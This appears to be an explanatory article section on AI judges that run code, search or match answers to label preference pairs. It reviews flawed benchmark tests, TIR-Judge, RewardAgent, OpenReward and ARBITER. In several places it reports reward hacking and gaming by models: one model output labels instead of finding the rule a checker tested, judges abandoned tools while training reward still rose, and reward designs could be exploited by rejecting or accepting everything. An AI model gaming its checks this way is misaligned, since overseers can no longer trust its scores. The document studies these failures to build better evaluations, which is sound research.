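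A stronger judge may also find a fault and still give the wrong verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible but wrong patches. At the high effort setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Running the code might not have shown the model anything new in those 16 cases, but a failed test would have made the defect harder to excuse. Developers can also ask the reviewer to list defects first, then apply a fixed rule for which ones lead to rejection.

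### Tests that reject correct code

Tests written by people can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and expert engineers had already screened it for bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. That is at least 16% of the full set.

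In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem is to add support for Python's type hints to a diagram tool. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails at once. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not specify. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

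OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 problems broken (27.4%), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The engineers reviewed only the 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

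The second audit also counted tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The AI-assisted review judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the problems, while the human engineers judged it to be the main fault in 9.4%. Tests that are too weak are probably harder to spot, since nothing appears to go wrong when a program passes.

Overly strict tests can bias preference labels as well as add random errors. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions from memory. For example, the hidden tests for one problem required a parameter that the description did not, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. If only one response in a pair came from a model that had seen the original fix, such tests would systematically favor that response, even when both programs worked.

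The tests may reject fewer valid solutions than the share of flawed problems suggests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 SWE-bench Verified problems. METR found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small and includes work by older models, whose patches were more likely to be plainly wrong. OpenAI concentrated on problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests should be most common.

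### Working code that reviewers reject

The main part of METR's study looked at patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that they would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others worked and fell short only of the project's quality standards.

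The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so the share may be lower today. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) manually compared 212 AI-written changes with the human versions and also found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

An AI judge can look for faults that tests miss, but it will make its own errors. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge with a rubric rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests for the original bug. Many of its reasons were plausible, such as that a fix left other parts of the same problem unsolved. But it rejected five patches for compilation errors even though all five had compiled and passed their tests.

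A labelling system can avoid that kind of mistake by giving the judge the test results and telling it not to dispute whether the code runs. The judge can then compare two passing programs on completeness and readability, if the label is meant to record those qualities. If the label should record only whether the code works, preferring the tidier program would be an error, and declaring a tie or running more tests would be better.

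## Checking calculations and exact instructions with small programs

Many prompts set requirements that a few lines of code can test, even when neither response contains code. A user might ask for fewer than 200 words, a table with four columns, or the total of a list of expenses. Language models often miscount, partly because they process text in chunks that can contain several letters. A program can count every letter and get the same result each time.

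### Counting letters

Xu and colleagues give an example from TIR-Judge, a judge they trained to write and run Python code. The user asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away. It has to be in English and in capitals throughout, and the letter O has to appear at least 40 times. Apart from the language, two lines of code can test these requirements:

```python
enough_o = text.count("O") >= 40
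all_caps = text == text.upper()
```

Xu and colleagues compared TIR-Judge with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built it from, which judged the same pair without running code.

| | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge's program | 58 O's, all capitals | 60 O's, not all capitals | A is better |
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 23 O's, all capitals | 20 O's, all capitals | B is better |

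Both responses have enough O's, but only Response A meets the capitals requirement, so A is the correct label. Qwen3-8B counted two O's in "IT HAS BEEN SO LONG SINCE YOU MOVED AWAY, AND I MISS YOU TERRIBLY", which has five. Its line-by-line counts for Response A add up to 26, but it gave a total of 23. It also missed the lower-case words in Response B. It concluded that both responses failed and chose B for having more O's, although its own totals were 20 for B and 23 for A.

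The judge still has to interpret the program's output. Response B has more O's, so a judge that rewarded the higher count would also choose B. Comparing each count with the stated minimum of 40 avoids this mistake.

A single published example doesn't show how often code helps. In the same study, adding a code tool raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 75.0% to 84.0% on pairs from IFEval, a set of prompts whose requirements a program can verify. Its score fell from 69.3% to 68.5% on IFBench, which also includes requirements about content and style.

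### RewardAgent's instruction checker

RewardAgent, the system from Peng and colleagues that adds checks to a reward model, tests instructions in four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and lists the requirements that a program could test.
2. It writes a separate Python function for each requirement. The function takes a response and returns true or false.
3. The system runs the functions. If one crashes, the model receives the code and the error message and writes a corrected version.
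4. Each requirement scores 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The response's score is the average.

One example in the prompts is a request for a summary of at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The model should turn these requirements into three functions. Its instructions are to use only requirements the user states explicitly and to ignore the answer's general quality.

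The repair step catches only code that fails to run. If a function counts characters when the user asked for a word limit, it will run without an error and give the wrong result. The model writes each function from the prompt alone, so the system can use the same function on both responses. A faulty function will often pass or fail both, which leaves the difference between their scores unchanged.

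Peng and colleagues measured the checker's contribution by replacing it with a single score from the same language model. On IFBench, this lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4% with GPT-4o mini and from 66.9% to 57.2% in the version built on Llama 3 8B.

The 15-point drop with GPT-4o mini is a slight overestimate of what the programs added. RewardAgent's reward model scored about 62.9% on its own, so the single score from GPT-4o mini may have made the results somewhat worse. The full system scored about 12.6 points higher than the reward model alone.

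Most of this gain came from pairs where the rejected response broke only one requirement. On those 264 pairs, accuracy rose from 59.5% with the reward model alone to 78.0% with RewardAgent. A program should help most with such pairs, because a response that breaks one rule can otherwise look excellent. However, averaging makes a single failure count for less as the number of requirements grows. Breaking one of two coded requirements lowers the score by 0.5, but breaking one of five lowers it by only 0.2, which a small difference in the reward model's scores could cancel out. If a broken requirement makes a response unacceptable, developers could reject it outright instead of averaging.

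### Requirements that cannot be coded

Peng and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, such as length and format, from soft constraints, such as tone and content. Some requirements fall between the two.

| Requirement | Can a program test it? |
|---|---|
| Reply in valid JSON, a standard data format | Yes |
| Use at most 200 words | Yes, after deciding whether "well-known" is one word or two |
| Include the word "refund" | Yes |
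| Explain the refund policy | Only roughly, because a response could mention refunds without explaining the policy |
| Sound sympathetic | No |

A developer might test a soft requirement indirectly, for example by using average sentence length to measure readability. This can reward responses that satisfy the program without doing what the user wanted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a benchmark on which models had to work out a general rule from examples. The checking program tested only whether the model's answer gave the right labels, and on up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

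RewardAgent's instruction score leaves out soft requirements such as tone, so a rude letter can get full marks if it is exactly the right length. A judge or reward model still has to assess the tone. It can do so alongside the program's results, as long as it doesn't count the words again.

### Recomputing a mathematical answer

The prompt for the Evaluation Agent's maths checker describes the model as a maths tutor and tells it to write and run code to check whether the given answer is correct. Findeis and colleagues added this separate tool because the general code tool had not worked well on maths in early tests.

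The results were mixed, but tools improved both judges' scores on RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems for which Findeis and colleagues paired each correct solution with a randomly chosen wrong one. The simple GPT-4o judge's score rose from 75.41% to 92.75%, and the Arena-Hard judge's score rose from 87.91% to 92.55%. The scores with tools come from a single run, but even the smaller gain of 4.6 points exceeds the margin of error of about 3.7 points that would apply to two separate samples of this size.

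On GSM8k hard pairwise, a set of 116 word problems that GPT-4o had failed, the tool-using judges were right about 56% of the time. The margin of error is about 9 points, so they may have been no better than chance. Some simpler judges improved with tools, but the Arena-Hard judge without tools did better than every tool-using judge.

Faulty labels explain little of this. For the two problems with wrong reference answers, the tool-using judges consistently preferred GPT-4o's answer, which was correct. Counting those choices as correct would add less than 2 points to their score.

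A more plausible explanation is that GPT-4o misread many of these problems. A program can't correct a misreading if the same model decides what the program should calculate. In the lemon-tree problem described earlier, for example, a checker could compute 12 years, accept GPT-4o's answer and reject the reference answer of 13.

This explanation is an inference, because Findeis and colleagues did not sort the problems by why GPT-4o failed. The RewardMATH results fit it, since those problems were not chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong. The Arena-Hard result fits less well, because that judge also runs on GPT-4o and writes its own answer before comparing the responses. If GPT-4o misread every problem in the same way, the judge should have done badly too. GPT-4o may have read some problems correctly on a second attempt, or noticed its mistake when it saw both solutions together.

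The 56% score is not enough to tell how common misreadings are. If the checker always sided with GPT-4o on misread problems and labelled every other pair correctly, 44% of the problems would have to be misread. If it guessed on the misread problems instead, 88% would have to be misread. A better test would have people sort the 116 failures into misreadings and calculation errors, then measure agreement on each group. If the explanation is right, tools should help much more with the calculation errors.

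### Matching answers to a reference

When a problem comes with a reference answer, a program can label a pair of responses without solving the problem. It extracts the final answer from each response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. If only one response matches, the program labels it as preferred. Developers often use such programs, called answer matchers here, to build mathematics training data.

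Matchers based on fixed rules rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matchers on four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. The matchers also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, probably because those models solve problems whose answers can take more complicated forms.

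A matcher can produce a false fail when the model writes a correct answer as a decimal instead of a fraction. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the reference was 448/15625, and the matcher rejected the exactly equal answer 0.028672 because it was not written as a fraction. Out of 500 answers, that matcher made 52 false fails and no false passes. Another matcher, described in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), did not treat two typesetting commands for the fraction one quarter as equivalent. *TinyV* (2025) found that ordinary words in an answer or its reference were the main cause of false fails.

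Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four matchers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning. The best matcher, a simple program that puts answers into a standard text form before comparing them, accepted 95.2% of the rewrites it was designed to handle. Two others were configurations of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The default configuration accepted 79.9% and the other 53.8%, the lowest of the four. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the default configuration's failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Real responses won't contain these variations in the same proportions, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use.

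Xin also found that one matcher systematically accepted certain wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000 to tolerate rounding, so when the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted any answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. Developers can avoid this by requiring an exact match for whole numbers.

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that the rules miss, but it may accept wrong ones. In the test with 500 answers, a model used as the matcher wrongly failed 81 and wrongly passed 168, about half the total. One response it wrongly passed had a blank final answer. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a newer grader made only one error in 114 constructed cases, also on a blank answer. Many of those cases were easy, such as exact copies of the reference. The errors on blank answers suggest using a simple rule to reject such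 answers before they reach the model.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by using a model to check only the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the share of correct answers that were accepted by about 3 percentage points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

### How matching errors affect preference labels

Suppose a matcher accepts 86% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent. Among pairs with one right and one wrong response, it labels 85% correctly, leaves almost 15% undecided and prefers the wrong response in about 0.1%. When the matcher rejects a right answer, the pair therefore usually goes unlabeled rather than getting the wrong label.

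Wrongly rejecting correct answers does more damage when both responses are right. If a matcher rejects 14% of correct answers and its errors are independent, it accepts one response and rejects the other in 24% of such pairs (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), creating a preference where there should be a tie. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a matcher's errors on responses to the same prompt, which would lower the figure to about 11%. A model trained on these labels would learn to prefer one notation over another. Developers can reduce the problem by using a second check to confirm that the rejected answer is wrong before they use the label.

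### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer doesn't show how a response reached it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but still gives the correct final answer, 5, because the question asks for the absolute value of x. In another solution, the correct value, 1003, simply appears after some confused steps.

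Whether this is a labelling error depends on the criterion. Both solutions should pass if the label records only the final answer, but they shouldn't both pass if the developer is training a maths tutor. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used human reviewers to check solutions step by step for omissions and conceptual errors, because existing models were not good enough at finding them.

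Newer models still have this weakness as judges. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) planted simple flaws in solutions without changing the correct final answers. Reasoning models that could solve the problems at least 90% of the time routinely missed the flaws, often after working out the correct answer themselves. Models' own reasoning may be improving faster than their judging. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier gap of about 16 percentage points between how often models' answers were correct and how often their reasoning was, but finds a smaller gap for the best models.

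A program can test some steps directly. If a response solves 2x = 10 and gets x = −5, the program can substitute −5 and get −10 instead of 10, which reveals the sign error. This works for equations and numerical claims, but not for a sentence such as "by symmetry, the other case is the same".

### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker can test every step of an argument if someone has written it in a language the checker can process. Lean is a widely used example. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so it rejects a plausible but invalid step.

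The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. If a translation accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, so a valid proof is worthless. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and others that were impossible to prove. They also cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, far less than the kernel's reliability might suggest.

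*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested whether models exploit this gap by choosing statements that are easier to prove. Across 303 logic problems, it found no systematic exploitation when a model wrote the statement and the proof together. Splitting the work into two stages still produced unfaithful translations, and the available detection methods missed some.

Formal checking is most useful for preference labels when both responses are attempts to prove the same statement and an expert has already checked that statement. Most chat responses are in ordinary language and would first need translating into a formal language. A failed attempt to prove a translated answer is weak evidence against it, because the answer may be right but hard to prove.

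## Training a judge to use tools

A judge with access to a tool still has to write a sensible query or program and interpret the result. Without training for this, the tool may help it little. Xu and colleagues gave a Python interpreter to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They tested both on PPE Correctness, a benchmark built from five sets of questions with checkable answers. Gemini's average accuracy on pairs rose from 74.8% to 78.0%, but Qwen's rose only from 65.5% to 65.7%.

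Qwen's average combines gains on some benchmarks with losses on others. It gained 5 points on mathematics problems and lost 3.5 on programming problems. On IFBench, the instruction-following pairs from Peng and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 52.5%. Gemini also got worse on some benchmarks, including RewardBench, where it fell from 93.4% to 90.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to a limit on the number of tool calls. Gemini sometimes made one call after another and failed to finish properly.

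### How TIR-Judge learns

Xu and colleagues built TIR-Judge by training Qwen models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. They used about 26,000 training examples with known labels, covering mathematics, reasoning, code, exact instructions, general chat and safety. Training on a pair has four steps:

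1. The judge makes eight attempts to label the pair, and can write and run code in each.
2. The software gives each attempt a reward.
3. It compares each reward with the average for the eight attempts.
4. It adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight labels are right or all eight are wrong, the software skips the pair. The researchers also exclude the interpreter's output from the training loss, so that the judge doesn't memorise results it should obtain by running code.

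The reward for an attempt is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9·I)

where R_c is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. I is 1 if the attempt meets both the format rules and the tool rules, and 0 otherwise. The tool rules require every program to run without errors and allow at most three calls. The table applies the formula to three attempts at a pair that calls for a letter count.

| Attempt | R_c | I | Reward |
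|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, program runs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct label, program crashes | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong label, program runs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Training can make an attempt less likely even when its label is correct. Suppose that two of the eight attempts earn 1, two earn 0.1 for a correct label with a crashed program, and four earn 0. The average is 0.275, so training makes the attempts that earned 0.1 less likely. If no attempt had earned 1, they would have been above average, and training would have made them more likely. The 0.1 reward therefore matters most early in training, when few programs work.

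On safety and general chat prompts, which make up about 19% of the training data, the format rules also forbid tool calls. A correct label earns 1 without a tool and 0.1 with one. This should discourage the kind of mistake Findeis and colleagues saw, where a judge fact-checked responses to a dangerous request instead of preferring the refusal. But it also discourages useful tool calls, since a general chat prompt can include a sum that a program ought to check.

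The researchers prepare the model for this training in two ways. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitates about 10,000 successful attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. TIR-Judge-Zero, which has no teacher, goes through reinforcement learning and then makes four new attempts at each prompt. The researchers keep one correct attempt per prompt, preferring short ones with few tool calls, and train the original model to imitate them before another round of reinforcement learning. They estimate that the 8-billion-parameter version costs about $340 to train for Distill and $690 for Zero.

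### What the training added

Both versions beat the untrained model on all six benchmarks, whether or not that model had the code tool.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| IFBench | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| CodeJudgeBench | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 66.3% |
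| RewardBench | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% | 87.9% | 90.1% |
| RM-Bench | 77.9% | 77.3% | 83.7% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| JudgeBench | 67.5% | 65.9% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.6% |

TIR-Judge-Zero improved most over Qwen3-8B without tools on tasks where a program can test the answer. It gained 22.4 points on the exact instructions in PPE Correctness, 13.8 on mathematics and 11.0 on code, but only 2.8 on general knowledge and 1.2 on graduate-level science.

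Better-written code explains only part of TIR-Judge-Zero's 16-point gain on IFBench over the untrained judge with code. Syntax errors fell only from about 5% to 1.2%, and other coding errors were already rare. Nearly all of the untrained judge's programs already ran, so its main fault was probably testing the wrong thing or misreading the output.

The table doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of extra training in judging. To separate them, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution turned off. The judge with the tool was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following. The text-only judge did slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench, where running code helps little.

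A larger judge can make up for the lack of a tool. RRM-32B, a text-only judge with four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge-Zero, scored almost the same on PPE Correctness (75.3%) and 7 points higher on CodeJudgeBench. It was also trained on far more data, about 420,000 examples. The strongest models of 2026 are well ahead of both. TIR-Judge's JudgeBench score is about the same as the one Subramanian reports for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, and more than 20 points below the one for Claude Opus 5.5. Training a small judge therefore makes most sense for developers who need low running costs or can't send their data to an outside company.

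TIR-Judge can't look anything up. On the factual questions in RewardBench 2, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 64.8%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4, although it beat that model on mathematics by 9 points. A judge that labels factual answers would need training with a search tool.

### OpenReward and its training pairs

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a tool-using judge from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. OpenReward can search Wikipedia, a collection of research papers, and PubMed, a database of medical literature. It reads the question and both responses, writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or gives a label.

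The researchers needed pairs of long factual answers with known labels, and produced more than 27,000 without human annotators. A language model read a document and wrote a question about it. A model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without. The label always favours the answer written with the document. They tested judges on 500 Wikipedia pairs, 500 scientific pairs and 1,000 medical pairs made the same way.

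| Judge | Search | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | No | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% | 51.33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 53.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 72.2% | 46.6% | 36.0% | 51.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 72.5% | 54.6% | 42.4% | 56.50% |
| GPT-4o | No | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.07% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.80% |
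| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 74.6% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 58.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% | 63.23% |
| RM-R1, trained on the same pairs | No | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.00% |
| OpenReward | Yes | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.33% |

Search raised the average scores of the four commercial models by 1.7 to 8.7 points. These models were told how to use search but were not trained to use it. Hu and colleagues further trained RM-R1, a text-only judge, on their own pairs, which raised its score from 54.17% to 68.00%. That was higher than any commercial model scored with search. OpenReward scored 23 points higher than the further-trained RM-R1.

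The medical pairs appear to be flawed. DeepSeek V3.1 chose the preferred response in only 33% of 1,000 pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The two kinds of response must therefore differ in some consistent way that led DeepSeek to choose against the label. The answers written from memory may have been more complete or easier to read, or many may have been better overall, in which case their labels are wrong. Either way, a judge trained on thousands of these pairs could learn to favour the kind of response DeepSeek rejected without getting better at checking facts.

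Some pairs may contain an obvious cue that lets a judge guess which response had the source document without knowing anything about the subject. In one pair printed in the paper, about a method for classifying French literary texts by genre, Answer A opens with "The provided information does not discuss the Balanced Winnow classifier", then answers from general knowledge. Answer B mentions the DEFT 2014 challenge, which isn't in the question and presumably comes from the document. One example can't show how common such cues are.

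RM-R1's 68.00% roughly shows how much a model of this size can learn from the text alone, including any cues in the wording. If that estimate is about right, such cues can't explain most of OpenReward's 91.33%. But the comparison is imperfect because RM-R1 had already gone through a different kind of training. A better comparison would be to train OpenReward itself with search turned off, as Xu and colleagues did with code execution.

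Search could also introduce a cue, because each question comes from a particular document and OpenReward searches collections of the same kind. If a search returns the source document, the judge only has to choose the response that resembles it. Agreement with a good source is a reasonable sign of accuracy, but this would work much less well on ordinary pairs, where neither response was copied from a page the judge can find. Removing the source documents from the search collections would show how much of the score depends on them. Another test would use pairs in which both responses were written with access to the document and one contains a planted error, much like the pairs in LongFact pairwise.

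A search may also have little influence on the label. In one published example, the question is how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. OpenReward first judges Answer A to be more detailed, then searches Wikipedia and finds material on Slavic influences, which it judges consistent with Answer A. It chooses that answer, mainly for its detail. The label is correct, but the judge already favoured Answer A before it searched.

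### Why rewarding the label alone can fail

OpenReward receives a reward of 1 for a correct label, plus 0.5 if it also chose a suitable search tool. It receives nothing for a wrong label, however well it searched. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only the label, the judge mostly stopped searching and its accuracy dropped. When they rewarded suitable searches even after a wrong label, it searched far too much. Doubling the bonus to 1 made no significant difference. The average scores for that comparison were 89.60% and 86.90%, neither of which matches the 91.33% in the main results.

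Deng and colleagues saw a similar collapse while developing ARBITER, the code-checking model that judges one program at a time. In a diagnostic run, they rewarded it only for correctly accepting or rejecting each program. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to over 70%. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

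A model could get a high reward on the training data without running any code. Of the 20,000 programs, 85% were faulty, so a model that rejected everything would get an average reward of 0.85. A balanced training set would remove this shortcut, but a model could still learn to rely on style or other surface cues.

The final version of ARBITER has to support a rejection with a script that generates a breaking input. Except for programs that don't compile, a correct rejection earns credit in stages:

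| Achievement | Credit |
|---|---|
| Correctly rejecting the program | 0.05 |
| Writing a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Generating a legal input | 0.10 |
| Making the program fail on that input | 0.75 |
| Naming the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Excluding programs that don't compile, a model that rejects everything without evidence would now earn only about 0.04 on average. The small credits for a working script and a legal input let the model start learning before it can find real faults.

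Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.00 at once, because no single input can prove that a program is right. This gives ARBITER an incentive to accept programs it can't break. Suppose it has found a legal input, but the program handles that input correctly. Rejecting the program would earn 0.20 if the program is faulty, while accepting it would earn 1.00 if the program is correct. If wrong verdicts earn nothing, accepting has the higher expected reward whenever the chance that the program is correct exceeds one in six.

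Deng and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program, which would raise that threshold to about 41%. They compared two otherwise matched training runs on the hard problems in USACO-Judge, which include 210 correct programs and 420 faulty ones.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 161 (77%) | 132 (63%) |
| Faulty programs accepted | 46 (11%) | 31 (7%) |

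The penalty may suit a developer who needs to keep faulty programs out of a product, but it would be a poor choice for preference labels. Assuming independent errors, the judge would correctly order 58% of pairs with one correct and one faulty program, down from 68% without the penalty. It would still order about 3% wrongly, because it would also reject more correct programs. The final ARBITER does not use the penalty.

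Rewarding evidence also encouraged longer attempts. In one run, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps. The share of attempts that the system aborted, almost always for running out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. Deng and colleagues added a penalty for unusually long successful attempts. Leaving it on throughout training eventually made the model worse at finding faults, so they switched it on and off.

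### Themis and judges outside their training data

Themis, the tool-using reward model from 2023, learned by imitation instead of trial and error. Li and colleagues collected 13,604 training examples, each with a question, a right answer and a wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers, as well as the reasoning and tool calls for Themis to copy. The training loss is the sum of the usual reward-model loss and a term that trains the model to reproduce the written steps.

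The average gain of almost 18 points over the same model without tools came largely from a few kinds of question. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 90.9% on translation and from 83.5% to 100% on questions about the weather, but by less than a point on questions that needed Wikipedia. Li and colleagues also checked whether Themis used what the tools returned. For example, they changed a weather report from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the answer originally marked correct was now wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly, so Themis was mostly following the tool's result.

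These results come from test questions made in the same way as the training data. On a sample of ordinary chat pairs from another dataset, Themis scored 55%. Li and colleagues give the sample size as 150 pairs, so the margin of error is about 8 points and Themis may have done no better than guessing. After training on another 500 examples from that dataset, it scored 70%, compared with 65.8% for the model without tools. With so few pairs, that difference is too small to show a benefit from tools.

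Given the 55% result, the near-chance scores that Findeis and colleagues got from Themis are unsurprising, although the causes suggested earlier may also have contributed. The researchers also point out that Themis needs a modified model and its own training, so developers can't apply the method to the latest closed models, whose parameters they can't change.

OpenReward's advantage also shrinks outside its own kind of data. It averaged 78.54% on two general benchmarks, PandaLM and RewardBench, compared with 78.14% for RRM-7B, a text-only judge. Hu and colleagues report a much larger lead over RM-R1 on RewardBench, 77.66% to 68.34%. But Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% for what appears to be the same version of RM-R1, which would put it well ahead of OpenReward. The two teams must have tested it differently. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, these scores are weak evidence that learning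 to search makes a judge better in general.

There is better evidence of transfer for TIR-Judge. Xu and colleagues used matching eight-word sequences to remove overlap between the training prompts and the test sets. Most of their instruction-following examples had requirements that a program could verify, yet the trained judge also improved on IFBench, which includes many requirements that a program can't verify. However, the test sets cover the same broad kinds of task as the training data. The researchers also showed each pair in only one random order, so we can't tell from the scores whether training reduced order bias.

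By 2026, researchers were applying this kind of training to narrower tasks. *AgentV-RL* applies it to mathematics. Agentic Verifier, also from 2026, helps to choose a working program from several candidates, which is closer to preference labelling than judging each program alone. Deng and colleagues compared ARBITER with Agentic Verifier's published results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They used eight candidates per problem from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Random choice picks a working program for 66.2% of the problems, Agentic Verifier for 73.6% and ARBITER for 76.8%. A perfect judge would reach 81.1%, because some problems have no working candidate. ARBITER's 3-point lead over Agentic Verifier is uncertain, because Deng and colleagues had to generate new candidates and did not match the amount of computing used.

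## Pairs that the checks leave wrong or make worse

External checks can improve the labels on some tasks and damage them on others. Developers can look for the damage before they use the labels:

1. Collect pairs outside the tools' intended tasks, such as general chat, creative writing and dangerous requests.
2. Label the pairs with the original judge, then with the whole system, including the router and the final step.
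3. List every pair whose label changed, and mark it as fixed or broken.
4. Read the broken pairs and note the cause, such as an unsuitable tool, a wrong result from a suitable tool, or a correct result that counted for too much.
5. Run the original judge again. Some labels will change by chance, and their number shows how many changes to expect without any tools.

The full list is necessary because gains and losses can cancel out. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions that needed no tool, with a related tool available. In one comparison, when they added an earlier tool call to the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 81 correct answers and gained 64, a net loss of only 17.

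An available tool can also cause errors on pairs where the model never calls it. Across the six models, making the tool available cut the share of correct answers from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool for only 7.8% of the questions. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its accuracy to 64.4%. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same with or without the tool.

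Answering questions is different from judging, so the effect on labels may be much smaller. The Evaluation Agent should avoid most of it because its fallback judge has no tools. A judge that always has tools is more likely to be affected.

### The test on chat and safety pairs

On the 1,554 chat and safety pairs described earlier, the Evaluation Agent used its fallback judge 73.9% of the time, and agreement fell by at most about 2 points. Findeis and colleagues saw a slight gain with the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge.

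The two-point loss is about 31 labels, but the researchers do not report how many labels the tools fixed and how many they broke. The tools ran on about 406 pairs, so they could have broken 31 labels and fixed none, or broken 100 and fixed 69.

The researchers also read 30 pairs on which the tools had run and the label was wrong in at least one run.

| | Wrong without tools too | Other failures | Total |
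|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable tool | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| No unsuitable tool | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 30 |

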